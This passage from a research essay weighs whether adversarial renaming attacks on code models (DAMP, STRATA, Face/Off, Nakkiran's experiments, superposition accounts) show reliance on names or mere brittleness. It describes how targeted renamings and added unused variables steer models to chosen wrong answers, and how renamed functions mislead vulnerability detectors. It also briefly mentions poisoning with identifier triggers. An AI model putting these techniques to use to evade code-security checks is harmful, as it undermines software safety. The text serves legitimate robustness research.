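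The renamings would also have to leave the original label correct. Otherwise, t might be a reasonable label for the edited program. If the attack chose names that any programmer would associate with t, its success would confirm only that descriptive names are informative.

No such experiment on code seems to have been published. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) collected 79 papers and lists no such experiment among its explanations for adversarial failures. A brief search of preprints also found none.

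### What researchers conclude about code models

Many researchers have nevertheless concluded, with varying confidence, that the failures of code models reveal what the models rely on. Yefet and colleagues attacked two graph networks that fill in a missing variable. Their targeted attack succeeded on 31% of programs with GGNN and 12% with GNN-FiLM, even though they allowed more search steps against GNN-FiLM. They hypothesize that GNN-FiLM may make more use of program structure, while GGNN "focuses mainly on the names". But failure rates can evidently also differ for reasons unrelated to reliance on names. Yefet and colleagues partly attribute code2vec's much higher failure rate to its size and its roughly 200,000 possible answers, compared with at most about five for the graph networks.

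In their survey, Yang, Fan and colleagues use evidence of what code models rely on to explain why they fail. They cite Rabin and colleagues, who found that code models can make predictions from a small fraction of a program's tokens, and call this the "fundamental explanation" for adversarial vulnerability. A model that depends on a few tokens would be easy to fool by changing them, but a model could also be easy to fool for other reasons, so the failures don't confirm the explanation. The survey also lists a probing study that found code models robust to semantics-preserving edits, and marks it as contrary to the mainstream.

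*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) draws a strong conclusion from only ten cases in which existing models had correctly repaired a security flaw. When the researchers gave local variables other suitable names, the models failed to produce an equivalent repair in 40–70% of cases, as judged by the first author. In one case, changing plenbytes to nbytes was enough to make the repair fail. The researchers conclude that the model had learned only "a superficial correlation between the specific variable name plenbytes and the patch" and had not learned to check a decoding function's return value.

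The failure is consistent with that conclusion, but the model would fail the same way if it had learned the rule imperfectly and almost any disturbance made it stop applying the rule. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding plenbytes to code that doesn't need the repair and checking whether the model makes the repair anyway.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the case most strongly among recent papers, stating that search models "prioritize superficial lexical matching over semantic reasoning". In its example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the code writes a table to a file. Renaming the function to load_fast and changing other names raised the model's similarity score from 0.26 to 0.68, although the code still writes a file. The names clearly had a large effect. But the attack could change only names, and its search for new names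 favoured words similar to those in the query, so the evidence doesn't support the comparison with semantic reasoning.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) also blames names, saying that confident errors on misleadingly renamed code come from "instability around renamed identifiers rather than from structural reasoning". On this account, a model may be able to follow a program's structure until a wrong name interferes. Programmers have a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading cues in code gave people a false first impression of what it did. Being misled by a name therefore doesn't prove that a reader can't follow the program.

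Shen and colleagues make a more limited claim. In the tasks, models and edits they tested, they find what they call lexical overemphasis, meaning that a model is disproportionately sensitive to names when the relevant structure stays the same. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) similarly summarises a 2023 paper as finding that names provide both "semantics and shortcuts".

### From one changed answer to a general rule

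A successful renaming proves that f(s, n) ≠ f(s, n′) for one program and one replacement. The claim that a model generally bases its answers on names covers most of the programs it normally receives, so it needs a further premise. In most of those programs, the names must affect the answer in the same way as in the attacked program, and strongly enough that the model would answer differently without the information they carry. Anyone who claims that the model relies on names "rather than structure" also has to show that changing the structure while keeping the names fixed has less effect on the answer.

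The premise can be false even if an attack always succeeds. A model could name every method correctly from its structure, except that it answers "contains" whenever a variable is called ttypes. Renaming a variable to ttypes would fool it on any method with a different correct name, even though variable names play no part in its answers on ordinary code. Attackers try to build similar models. The survey by Yang, Fan and colleagues describes poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a particular identifier triggers a chosen output. The model must perform normally on other code to avoid suspicion.

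Those who infer reliance can reply that code2vec learned its response to ttypes by training on real code, and that nobody planted it. Names are informative in real code, so a general tendency to use names is a more likely explanation than an isolated quirk. This is a good reason to take the premise seriously, but it doesn't establish how much weight the model gives names when the program's structure already supports the right answer.

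Using failures to infer what a model relies on is harder than the linear classifier in Ilyas and colleagues' theory makes it look. In that classifier, each feature's weight is the same for every input, but in a deep network the effect of a name can depend on the rest of the program. Even in the linear case, an attack can push a feature to an extreme value, so a feature that decides an attacked example may rarely decide an ordinary one.

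The premise may also hold for one task but not another. Shen and colleagues found that renaming a variable had little effect on models' predictions of its type when the surrounding code determined that type.

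## The case that failures show only brittleness

Researchers who see only brittleness reply that a successful attack gives no reason to think names matter in the same way on ordinary programs. Training fits a model to programs that people have written and leaves its answers on other programs largely to chance. The attacker searches those other programs for one the model gets wrong.

If a function has five variables and the vocabulary contains 10,000 names, there are about 10²⁰ ways to rename the variables, and programmers would write hardly any of them. A model that failed on only one renaming in a billion would still fail on 10¹¹ of them. A good search may find one of these failures, but the model's answer on that renaming needn't reflect how it produces answers for the code it normally receives.

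*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post about adversarial examples, compares a trained network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs the tests don't cover. It also mentions evidence against this comparison. An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong answer, whereas programmers working separately would rarely write the same bug.

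### Adversarial images without useful features

The most direct experimental support comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make adversarial images that contain none of the useful patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues. An ordinary attack follows the gradient toward the wrong class, so it may add real features of that class to the image. For example, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may turn the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

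To prevent this, he trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same task and searched for a small change to the image that lowered

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y).

Here f is the network under attack, x the image, t the chosen wrong class and y the right one. The first term is low when f predicts t, and the second is low when the other ten networks still predict y. A pattern that helps to identify planes would also affect the other networks, so the attack has to exploit some peculiarity of f.

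He then repeated the retraining experiment with shifted labels, training a new network on altered images, each labeled as the class after its original one. The table gives his results for attacks that limit the overall size of the change to each image.

| | Ordinary attack | Attack designed to avoid useful features |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Produces the same wrong answer in a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
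| Retrained network gives the correct label on normal images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Retrained network gives the shifted label on normal images | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Both attacks almost always worked, but a network trained on the second set of images learned from their visible content and learned almost nothing from the alterations. Nakkiran concludes that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them".

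He also showed that a network can be fragile even when nothing in the task makes it so. The task was to tell almost uniformly black images from almost uniformly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. On a scale where the two colours are −1 and 1, a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Once a network had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost all test images. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

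The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accept all of this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They say their claim was that attacks made by standard methods exploit useful features, so removing the bugs would not remove the problem, and that they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They also think the new results support their view, because the images that failed to fool other networks were the ones that taught a new network nothing.

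*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a different objection, that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images, all of them mislabeled, and it still did well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a network can learn from such errors only if they reflect useful features. For example, if a model labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a new model can learn the same association from the mistake.

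This exchange leaves both explanations open for code. DAMP and ALERT have no term that keeps other models' answers correct, so they resemble the ordinary image attack, which did pick up useful features. But that attack changes every pixel slightly, while DAMP and ALERT change whole names, so without a relabelling experiment on code we can't tell whether they pick up useful features too.

### Artefacts and overlapping features

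One argument from the philosophy of science is that adversarial patterns may be processing artefacts, rather than useful features of the data or random bugs. A processing artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the interaction of an instrument with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who concludes that the horn itself has changed is mistaken, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. The patterns behind adversarial examples could likewise be reproducible, and even help with prediction, while depending on how the network processes its input. If so, we would have to understand where they come from before treating them as evidence about the data.

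Recent work on superposition describes one way such patterns could arise. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features than that, a network has to let some directions overlap, and this arrangement is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

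aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over all other features i.

The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so it stays small.

Suppose a network represents three method names in two dimensions, with "sort" at (1, 0), "contains" at (0, 1) and "parse" at (−0.6, 0.8). A program provides evidence of 1 for "sort" and 0.8 for "contains", and the network correctly answers "sort". A renaming then adds evidence of 0.2 for "parse". The score for "sort" falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, and the score for "contains" rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The network now answers "contains", although "sort" still has the most evidence and the renaming added none for "contains".

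Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this account on small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. They predicted the best attack from the arrangement of directions and compared it with the one a gradient search found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

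They also found a reason why attacks might transfer between models. When the classes in the training data were unrelated, separately trained networks had different arrangements of directions, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for useful features than Engstrom and colleagues suggest, because networks trained on similar data may also share the same interference.

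The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a network's final representation of ten classes into two dimensions, interference predicted the attacks' effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a second network to separate a standard image classifier's internal activity into features. In the last stage they examined, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images. They suggest that superposition also explains the retraining result of Ilyas and colleagues, because the altered images would contain combinations of individually useful features. They couldn't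 vary the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition caused.

Interference supports a third reading, between the other two. In the example above, the network may well use "parse" as a feature on ordinary programs, so the failure involves something the network has learned. But it would be wrong to infer from the failure that the network takes the new name as a sign of "contains". Neither team tested models of code. The basic condition for interference holds for language models, since Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions. Interference is therefore possible in such models, but this doesn't show that it causes the failures after renaming.

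### Meaningless names and long vectors

Some names that make models fail have no meaning. When Yefet and colleagues gave the name scsqbhj to a variable in an unrelated C# method, a graph network filled a blank with the field SourceType instead of the correct DestinationType. If models failed only on names with misleading meanings, the brittleness reading would be hard to defend.

No programmer associates scsqbhj with sources or destinations. The search could choose any characters, and it found a string that happened to push the network toward the wrong field. Those who see only brittleness consider this a typical adversarial example.

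The variable was originally called destination, which shares a word with the correct answer, DestinationType. Removing that word may have weakened the evidence for the correct answer, in which case the network was relying on a meaningful name. Testing many other random strings in place of destination would help to identify the cause. If most of them caused the same error, the loss of the original name would be the likely cause, and if almost none did, the error would depend on something peculiar to scsqbhj.

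In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) attacked code2seq with variable names chosen by a rule that ignores meaning. Code2seq splits a name into its component words and adds up the vectors of the first five. Training changes a word's vector only when the word occurs in the training data, and a huge number of the words there are rare. After training, 90% of the vectors were less than 0.05 from their random starting points. The longest vectors mostly belonged to fairly common words, though the most common, such as get and set, had short ones. The attack renamed a randomly chosen local variable using words picked at random from those with long vectors.

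A long vector can have a large effect whatever the word means. Networks repeatedly multiply an input vector e by learned weights w, and each product has the form

w · e = |w| |e| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. What the network has learned to associate with a word is mainly a matter of the vector's direction, which determines the angle. The length |e| scales the result up or down at any angle. Repeating a word five times in a name gives the vector 5e, which has the same direction and five times the length, so it can drown out the rest of the program.

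On the model trained with the most data, one word with a long vector lowered F1, the score for predicted method names, from 0.608 to 0.542. A word from the whole vocabulary lowered it about as much, to 0.536. Five different words with long vectors lowered it to 0.396, and one such word repeated five times lowered it to 0.360. The largest drops therefore came from names that combined several long vectors, and few programmers would repeat a word five times in a name. Finding harmful names by vector length shows that the network can be overwhelmed, but it is not evidence that the network used the meaning of those names.

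However, vector length isn't entirely separate from what the model has learned. Springer and colleagues think the long vectors belong to the relatively few words that matter for the task. In a targeted attack, they repeated a chosen word five times and checked whether it appeared in the predicted method name. Words with long vectors appeared in 37.1% of cases on the largest model and 58.7% on the smallest, compared with 3.9% and 2.1% for words from the whole vocabulary. Length therefore affected whether the inserted word had an influence, but the network was evidently responding to more than the size of its input, because the wrong answer often contained that particular word.

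### Failures caused by extra parentheses

Names tell a reader something about a program, but redundant parentheses add nothing to the logic, since (a) && (b) is the same condition as a && b. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, tested whether such edits affect language models that write assertions in SystemVerilog, a language for describing digital circuits. An assertion states a condition that the circuit must satisfy.

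The models were given code with nested or chained conditions and had to write the exact condition under which each assignment runs. For example, the code might set x to y when a is true, and otherwise set x to z when b is true. The second assignment then runs only when a is false and b is true, so an assertion that mentions only b is wrong.

Aditi used 40 programs with 295 assignments, though reordering applied to only 38 programs and 280 assignments. One edit reversed the order of conditions joined by the same operator, another replaced all names with neutral ones such as id_000, and the last added redundant parentheses. If B answers are correct before an edit and L of these are wrong after it, then

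invariance failure = L / B.

Overall accuracy can hide these losses. If G wrong answers become right and L right answers become wrong, accuracy over N answers changes by (G − L) / N, which is positive whenever G is larger than L.

| Model | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Invariance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Reorder conditions | 70.0% | 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
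| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Rename | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Add parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Reorder conditions | 53.2% | 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Rename | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Add parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

Renaming improved DeepSeek's accuracy by almost ten percentage points. The model corrected 60 of its 136 wrong answers but lost 31 of its 159 right ones, so almost a third of all its answers changed between right and wrong.

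Adding parentheses did more damage than renaming in both models. It seems likely that DeepSeek's grasp of these conditions is shaky and that many small changes can upset it. If its 19.5% loss after renaming proved that it relies on names, its 27.0% loss after adding parentheses would prove that it relies on the absence of parentheses. A manual check of 30 lost answers also fits a shaky grasp of the conditions, since most had errors in the logic, such as a missing condition from an earlier branch, whichever edit had been made.

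One reply is that parentheses carry meaning for a model trained on human code. Programmers often add them where the grouping matters, so a model may have learned to treat them as a sign of something unusual. Aditi lists learned habits of code style among the possible causes, along with how the model splits text into tokens and the reduced precision of its stored weights, but doesn't say which is responsible. The sample is also small, and the 95% intervals for the losses after adding parentheses run from 10.5% to 34.1% for Qwen and from 17.1% to 36.9% for DeepSeek. A model that is fragile in general may still rely on names.

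Before attributing lost answers to an edit, an experimenter also needs to know how many would be lost without it. Many language models choose each token at random according to its probability. If such a model has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly, then on a second run with the same programs it will miss about 20% of the questions it first answered correctly. Its accuracy will stay at about 80%. An invariance failure rate of 20% after an edit would therefore be no evidence that the edit had an effect. Running every unedited program several times gives the baseline.

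Both models in this experiment always took the most probable token, so repeated runs should mostly agree, though the study reports none. Even without randomness, a trivial edit can change a model's answer. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the edit can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. A harmless edit such as added parentheses is therefore a useful second baseline. If renaming does no more damage than that, the experiment provides no evidence that the models depend especially on names. The comparison is rough, though, because the two edits change the text by different amounts.

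### Unnatural programs and invalid edits

Adversarial programs may also be poor evidence of how models handle ordinary code because they look so little like it. Yefet and colleagues expected this difference and based one of their defences on it. The defence finds the variable whose vector is farthest from the average vector of the program's other names and constants, and hides that variable's name from the model if the distance exceeds a threshold.

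Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, had GPT-4 rate successful adversarial programs from four attacks on three models. GPT-4 scored the programs from 1 to 5 on how well each name fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. The average was 1.16 for MHM and 1.94 for ALERT, which was designed to produce natural names. The highest average of any attack was 2.33. Mu and colleagues conclude that more than 80% of the adversarial programs are detectable. In one example, which GPT-4 scored 2, an attack had changed swapBlank to swapBlace and renamed a method from copy to create.

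Human raters had given ALERT's edits an average of 3.95 in the study by Yang and colleagues. The two scores come from different programs and different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. A name that looks acceptable to someone comparing two short snippets may still be a poor choice by a programmer's standards. The GPT-4 averages cover only attacked programs. Some ordinary code also has bad names, and without scores for ordinary code we can't tell how far below normal the attacked programs are.

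Mu and colleagues also trained a model to replace unnatural names with better ones. This restored the attacked models' correct answers in about 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. If the failures show only brittleness, the models recovered because the programs looked normal again. But the better names also describe what the code does, so a model that relies on names would recover too.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing more natural edits. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) argues for testing repair tools on changes that occur naturally, because attacks are designed to find edge cases, and proposes criteria and a metric for naturalness. Unnatural inputs can also be informative. Psychologists, for example, use optical illusions, which are artificial drawings, to study ordinary vision. An unnatural edit can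 likewise show how a model handles ordinary code if the same process is at work in both cases, and a low naturalness score can't establish whether it is.

A more basic problem is that some edits change what the program does. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) took the code for 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving edits to C and C++ programs from four earlier publications, checked each one by hand, and found that 23 changed the program's behaviour. When a model changes its answer after such an edit, the new answer may be correct for the edited program.

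The audit doesn't show how many published failures are affected, and an edit can change a program's behaviour without changing the right answer to the task. The audit is also weaker evidence against the best-known examples, because Yefet and colleagues made only simple edits to variables and checked that each new name was not already in use.

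## Whether wrong answers follow the meaning of the changed names

If a model relies on the meaning of names, false names should lead it to the particular wrong answer they describe, whereas errors caused by brittleness alone should be scattered across different wrong answers.

A directional test takes a program A and gives it the names of another program B, the donor. Let b be the answer that would be right for B. A model may also answer b for unrelated reasons, such as b being common in its training data, so the experimenter needs a comparison with names from some third program C. The pull of B's names is

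P(answer b | A with B's names) − P(answer b | A with C's names).

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 programs when they are given B's names, and 30 of those wrong answers are b. If C's names produce b only twice, the pull is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If B's names also produce b only twice, the pull is zero, because B's names cause errors but don't make b any more likely than C's names do.

### Four versions of each program

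Shen and colleagues ran several directional tests in September 2026 with a method they call Face/Off. It presents each program in up to four versions that differ only in the names the code defines. One version keeps the original names. The "perturbative" version replaces them with names of similar meaning. The researchers chose these using CodeBERT's internal representations, without checking which would hurt the model under test. The "anonymous" version uses placeholders such as func0 and var0. The "confusing" version uses names from another program, chosen at random, and assigns them by type and order of appearance. That program didn't have to do something very different, so some borrowed names may fit the code by chance.

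The researchers used four tasks, and the table covers three of them. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a program. In search, the model ranks programs, and its score is the average of 1/rank for the right program, multiplied by 100. In completion, the model completes a function from its first lines, without the English description of the problem.

| Task | Model | Original | Perturbative | Anonymous | Confusing |
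|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (accuracy, %) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 71.46 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
| | LLaMA 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Search (score) | CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| | Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
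| Completion (solved, %) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| | LLaMA 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

The paper reports GPT-3.5-turbo's matching accuracy with placeholders as 67.61% in one place and about 71.5% in two others. In the remaining task, summarisation, the researchers scored eight models by how much their summaries overlapped with a human-written description. Borrowed names gave every model its lowest score on every task.

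Shen and colleagues also added a block of dead code to the original programs in the matching task, which provides a baseline for these losses. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 78.27% to 64.00%, a larger loss than placeholders caused, so general fragility could explain much of what renaming did to this model. The other three models lost less than one percentage point from the dead code but between 17 and 23 points from borrowed names, a difference that general fragility isn't enough to explain.

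The completion results fit the meaning account less well. All four models did worse with names of similar meaning than with placeholders, although similar names should preserve most of the original information. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that the new names bring associations of their own. Slightly unsuitable names might also lower a model's performance simply because they are odd.

### A choice between two descriptions

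These scores don't measure whether the wrong answers follow the meaning of the changed names. To test that, the researchers showed each model a program with two descriptions, the correct one and the donor's, and asked which one fitted the program.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
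| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

GPT-4o-mini did exactly as well with placeholders as with the original names, so it didn't need those names to choose correctly. With borrowed names, it chose the description of the program the names came from for almost a quarter of the programs. Neither the loss of the original names nor renaming itself can explain these errors.

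But the only wrong answer this test offers is the donor's description, so every error matches the donor, whatever caused it. A model that guessed on 47% of the programs and otherwise did as well as before would also score about 76%. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.39% is close to what guessing on every program would produce. To check for guessing, the experimenter could leave the donor's names in the code but offer the correct description next to an unrelated one. The model should then make far fewer mistakes than in the original test if the names were leading it to choose the donor's description, but about as many if they merely confuse it.

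The matching task partly addresses this. With borrowed names in the code, three of the four models still rejected more than 96% of wrong descriptions, though LLaMA 3 rejected only 82%. The paper describes the wrong descriptions as randomly selected, and it is unclear whether any belonged to the donors. If none did, the three models could still recognise an unrelated description and were misled specifically by the donor's.

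### Summaries and completions

Summaries are a better test because they are open-ended, so a wrong one could describe anything. Shen and colleagues took the summaries that models wrote for programs with borrowed names and measured their textual similarity to three descriptions: the correct one, the donor's and a random one. The summaries were most similar to the correct description and least similar to the random one, with the donor's in between. The order was the same when the researchers used the models' own summaries as the descriptions. This measure is close to the pull defined above, with similarity in place of probability. The effect was positive but partial, since the summaries stayed closer to the correct description than to the donor's.

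Similarity here means shared words, which limits what the result can show. If a sorting routine's array is renamed `urls`, a model might write that the function "sorts the urls". That summary gets the operation right but still shares a word with the description of the web-related function the name came from.

Another experiment by the researchers shows how much these scores depend on vocabulary. They shuffled all the tokens of each program, which destroyed its syntax, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize the result. These summaries overlapped with the human descriptions about as much (15.04) as summaries of intact programs whose names had been replaced with placeholders (14.97). Summaries of the original programs scored 18.75.

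Completions give clearer evidence of a mistaken interpretation, because the model has to write particular operations. In one example, the function computes a mean absolute deviation, and the part shown to the model divides the sum of a list by its length. GPT-3.5-turbo finished the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was renamed even_odd_count and the variable holding the average was renamed even_count, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the two counts, although nothing in the visible operations suggested this. The researchers point out that this is a single case. A count of how many failed completions do what the donor's name describes would be more informative.

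The researchers also replaced one name at a time and scored the resulting summaries. Replacing the function's name lowered the average score to 16.78, compared with 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. Function names occurred only 1.1 times per program on average, and parameters 3.3 times. If renaming lowered scores only by changing tokens, replacing parameters should have lowered them more. Function names usually describe the whole program, so the order of the scores is consistent with an effect of meaning. However, function names also differ from other names in position and are probably the most likely to share words with a summary.

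### When the code settles the answer

In summarisation and search, names are legitimate evidence, so a model that loses accuracy without them isn't necessarily giving them too much weight. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control in which the code alone determines the answer. They selected 317 Python variables, from 217 projects, whose types follow from nearby literals and operations. A model had to choose each variable's type from 15 labels. The variable kept its name or received either a placeholder or a real name associated with a conflicting type, as if a programmer had called a list "count".

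| Name given to the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Conflicting name | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Changing the names did not significantly change any model's accuracy compared with the original names. The only significant difference was between two kinds of changed names. GPT-4o-mini was 5.4 points more accurate with conflicting names than with placeholders, but it should have been less accurate if it was following the names' meaning. The researchers conclude that names have less influence when the surrounding code is enough to determine the answer.

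The control also changed fewer names than the main experiments, one per program rather than every name the code defined, so a smaller effect was likely whatever the task. Many of the variables had simple types that the models almost always identified. Giving every variable a name that suggests the wrong type would be a fairer comparison with the other tasks.

### Warnings and further training

If names mislead a model through their meaning, a warning about them might help. Shen and colleagues told models that the names might have been altered and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before summarising. In another version, they included examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. Several scores with borrowed names improved while scores with the original names hardly changed, so the help was fairly specific to misleading names. No prompt closed the gap between scores with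 original and borrowed names.

They also fine-tuned three smaller models, training them further on the summarisation task. After fine-tuning on ordinary code, CodeT5 scored 22.64 with original names and 11.69 with borrowed ones. After fine-tuning on anonymised code, it scored 20.85 and 14.95. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of the two kept the score with original names at 22.68 but raised the score with borrowed names only to 12.34. CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed much the same pattern.

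All three models, when fine-tuned only on placeholders, still did better with original names than with placeholders (20.85 versus 19.24 for CodeT5). This counts against pure brittleness, because a model that is merely fragile on unfamiliar inputs should do best on the kind of program it has just been trained on. The models had presumably learned what names suggest during their earlier training and kept using that knowledge, though that training had also made ordinary names familiar.

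Shen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the models, tasks and edits they tested. They describe borrowed names as a stress test that doesn't measure how often models fail in real projects, and they note that outputs alone don't show what inside a model causes the failures. The models' age is another limit, since the large ones date from 2024, about two years before the study, and CodeBERT dates from 2020. Newer models may or may not check names against the code more carefully.

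### Names chosen by counting

A targeted attack fixes the wrong answer in advance, but a gradient search like DAMP looks for any name that produces that answer, sensible or not. The co-occurrence baseline of Yefet and colleagues is better evidence on whether wrong answers follow the names' meaning, because it relies only on counts from the training data and does not use the model under attack.

The table shows the share of methods for which code2vec produced the wrong label the attacker chose. In "Label", the attacker used the label itself as the variable's name and also tried similar names. All three attacks had the same number of tries.

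| Chosen label | Rename: label | Rename: co-occurrence | Rename: DAMP | Unused variable: label | Unused variable: co-occurrence | Unused variable: DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| init | 15.5% | 25.7% | 51.6% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
| mergeFrom | 27.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 0.2% | 70.7% | 77.4% |
| size | 0.5% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| isEmpty | 11.4% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.4% |
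| clear | 10.4% | 11.0% | 17.2% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| remove | 15.1% | 15.2% | 36.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| value | 0.2% | 28.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| load | 13.3% | 14.5% | 44.4% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| add | 7.1% | 13.3% | 31.4% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| run | 4.9% | 59.1% | 48.5% | 0.6% | 37.1% | 22.4% |

Adding an unused variable is the cleaner test because it removes nothing from the program, although counting outperformed the gradient search on only two of the ten labels. Adding one variable, with a name chosen only by counting, made code2vec predict "mergeFrom" for 71% of methods. Code2vec has about 200,000 possible labels, so scattered errors would very rarely match the chosen one.

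This strongly supports a directional effect for some labels. Where DAMP did far better than counting, some of its names may work because of quirks in the network. But counting is also a crude way to find associations, because a name that occurs only once in the training data gets a perfect score for the label of the method it appears in.

The label itself was never the best variable name for making the network predict that label. Calling a variable "size" made the network predict "size" for only 0.5% of methods. Code2vec has separate vectors for variable names and method labels, so identical spelling creates no link between them. A name's "meaning" for this network depends on which methods contained it during training, so even ttypes could mean "contains" if it occurred mostly in methods with that label. The network can use such associations, but it keeps most of its accuracy when all variable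 names are hidden.

The graph networks look more like the brittle model. Yefet and colleagues also attacked them by randomly changing a name's characters, giving this method as many tries as DAMP. Against GGNN, random changes produced the chosen wrong answer in 2.2% of programs and any wrong answer in 3.8%, while DAMP did so in 31.0% and 42.0%. Losing the original name of an unrelated variable seldom changed the answer, so a string like scsqbhj probably works because of something peculiar to that string.

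### The direction of errors in vulnerability detection

A security verdict has only two values, so it is hard to test whether wrong verdicts follow the meaning of an edit. Suppose a researcher marks vulnerable functions as safe and a detector then misses more of them. The detector may have responded to the meaning of the marking, or the edit may have disrupted its predictions, and either would turn "vulnerable" into "safe". The researcher therefore also needs to add the marking to functions that really are safe. The detector would flag fewer of these if it were responding to the meaning, and more if the edit were only disrupting its predictions.

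In *SoK*, a review of security problems in AI coding tools, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six large language models and a smaller network, UniXcoder, on C and C++ functions. The successful attacks renamed functions to suggest that they were vulnerable or safe, or added a sanitising step that left the flaw in place. The review reports that these attacks usually misled models in the intended direction, except that GPT-4o and UniXcoder didn't follow names intended to make unsafe functions look safe.

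For each of these attacks, however, the test programs were either all vulnerable or all safe, so the results can't separate persuasion from confusion in the way just described. The paper's appendix lists vulnerable programs for the edit described as applying to safe functions, and safe programs for the reverse, so one pair of labels is probably swapped. Some models did lose more than half of their accuracy after an edit, which leaves them right less than half the time. Confusion alone would tend to push a model toward 50%, so this suggests persuasion, unless the model already strongly favored one answer.

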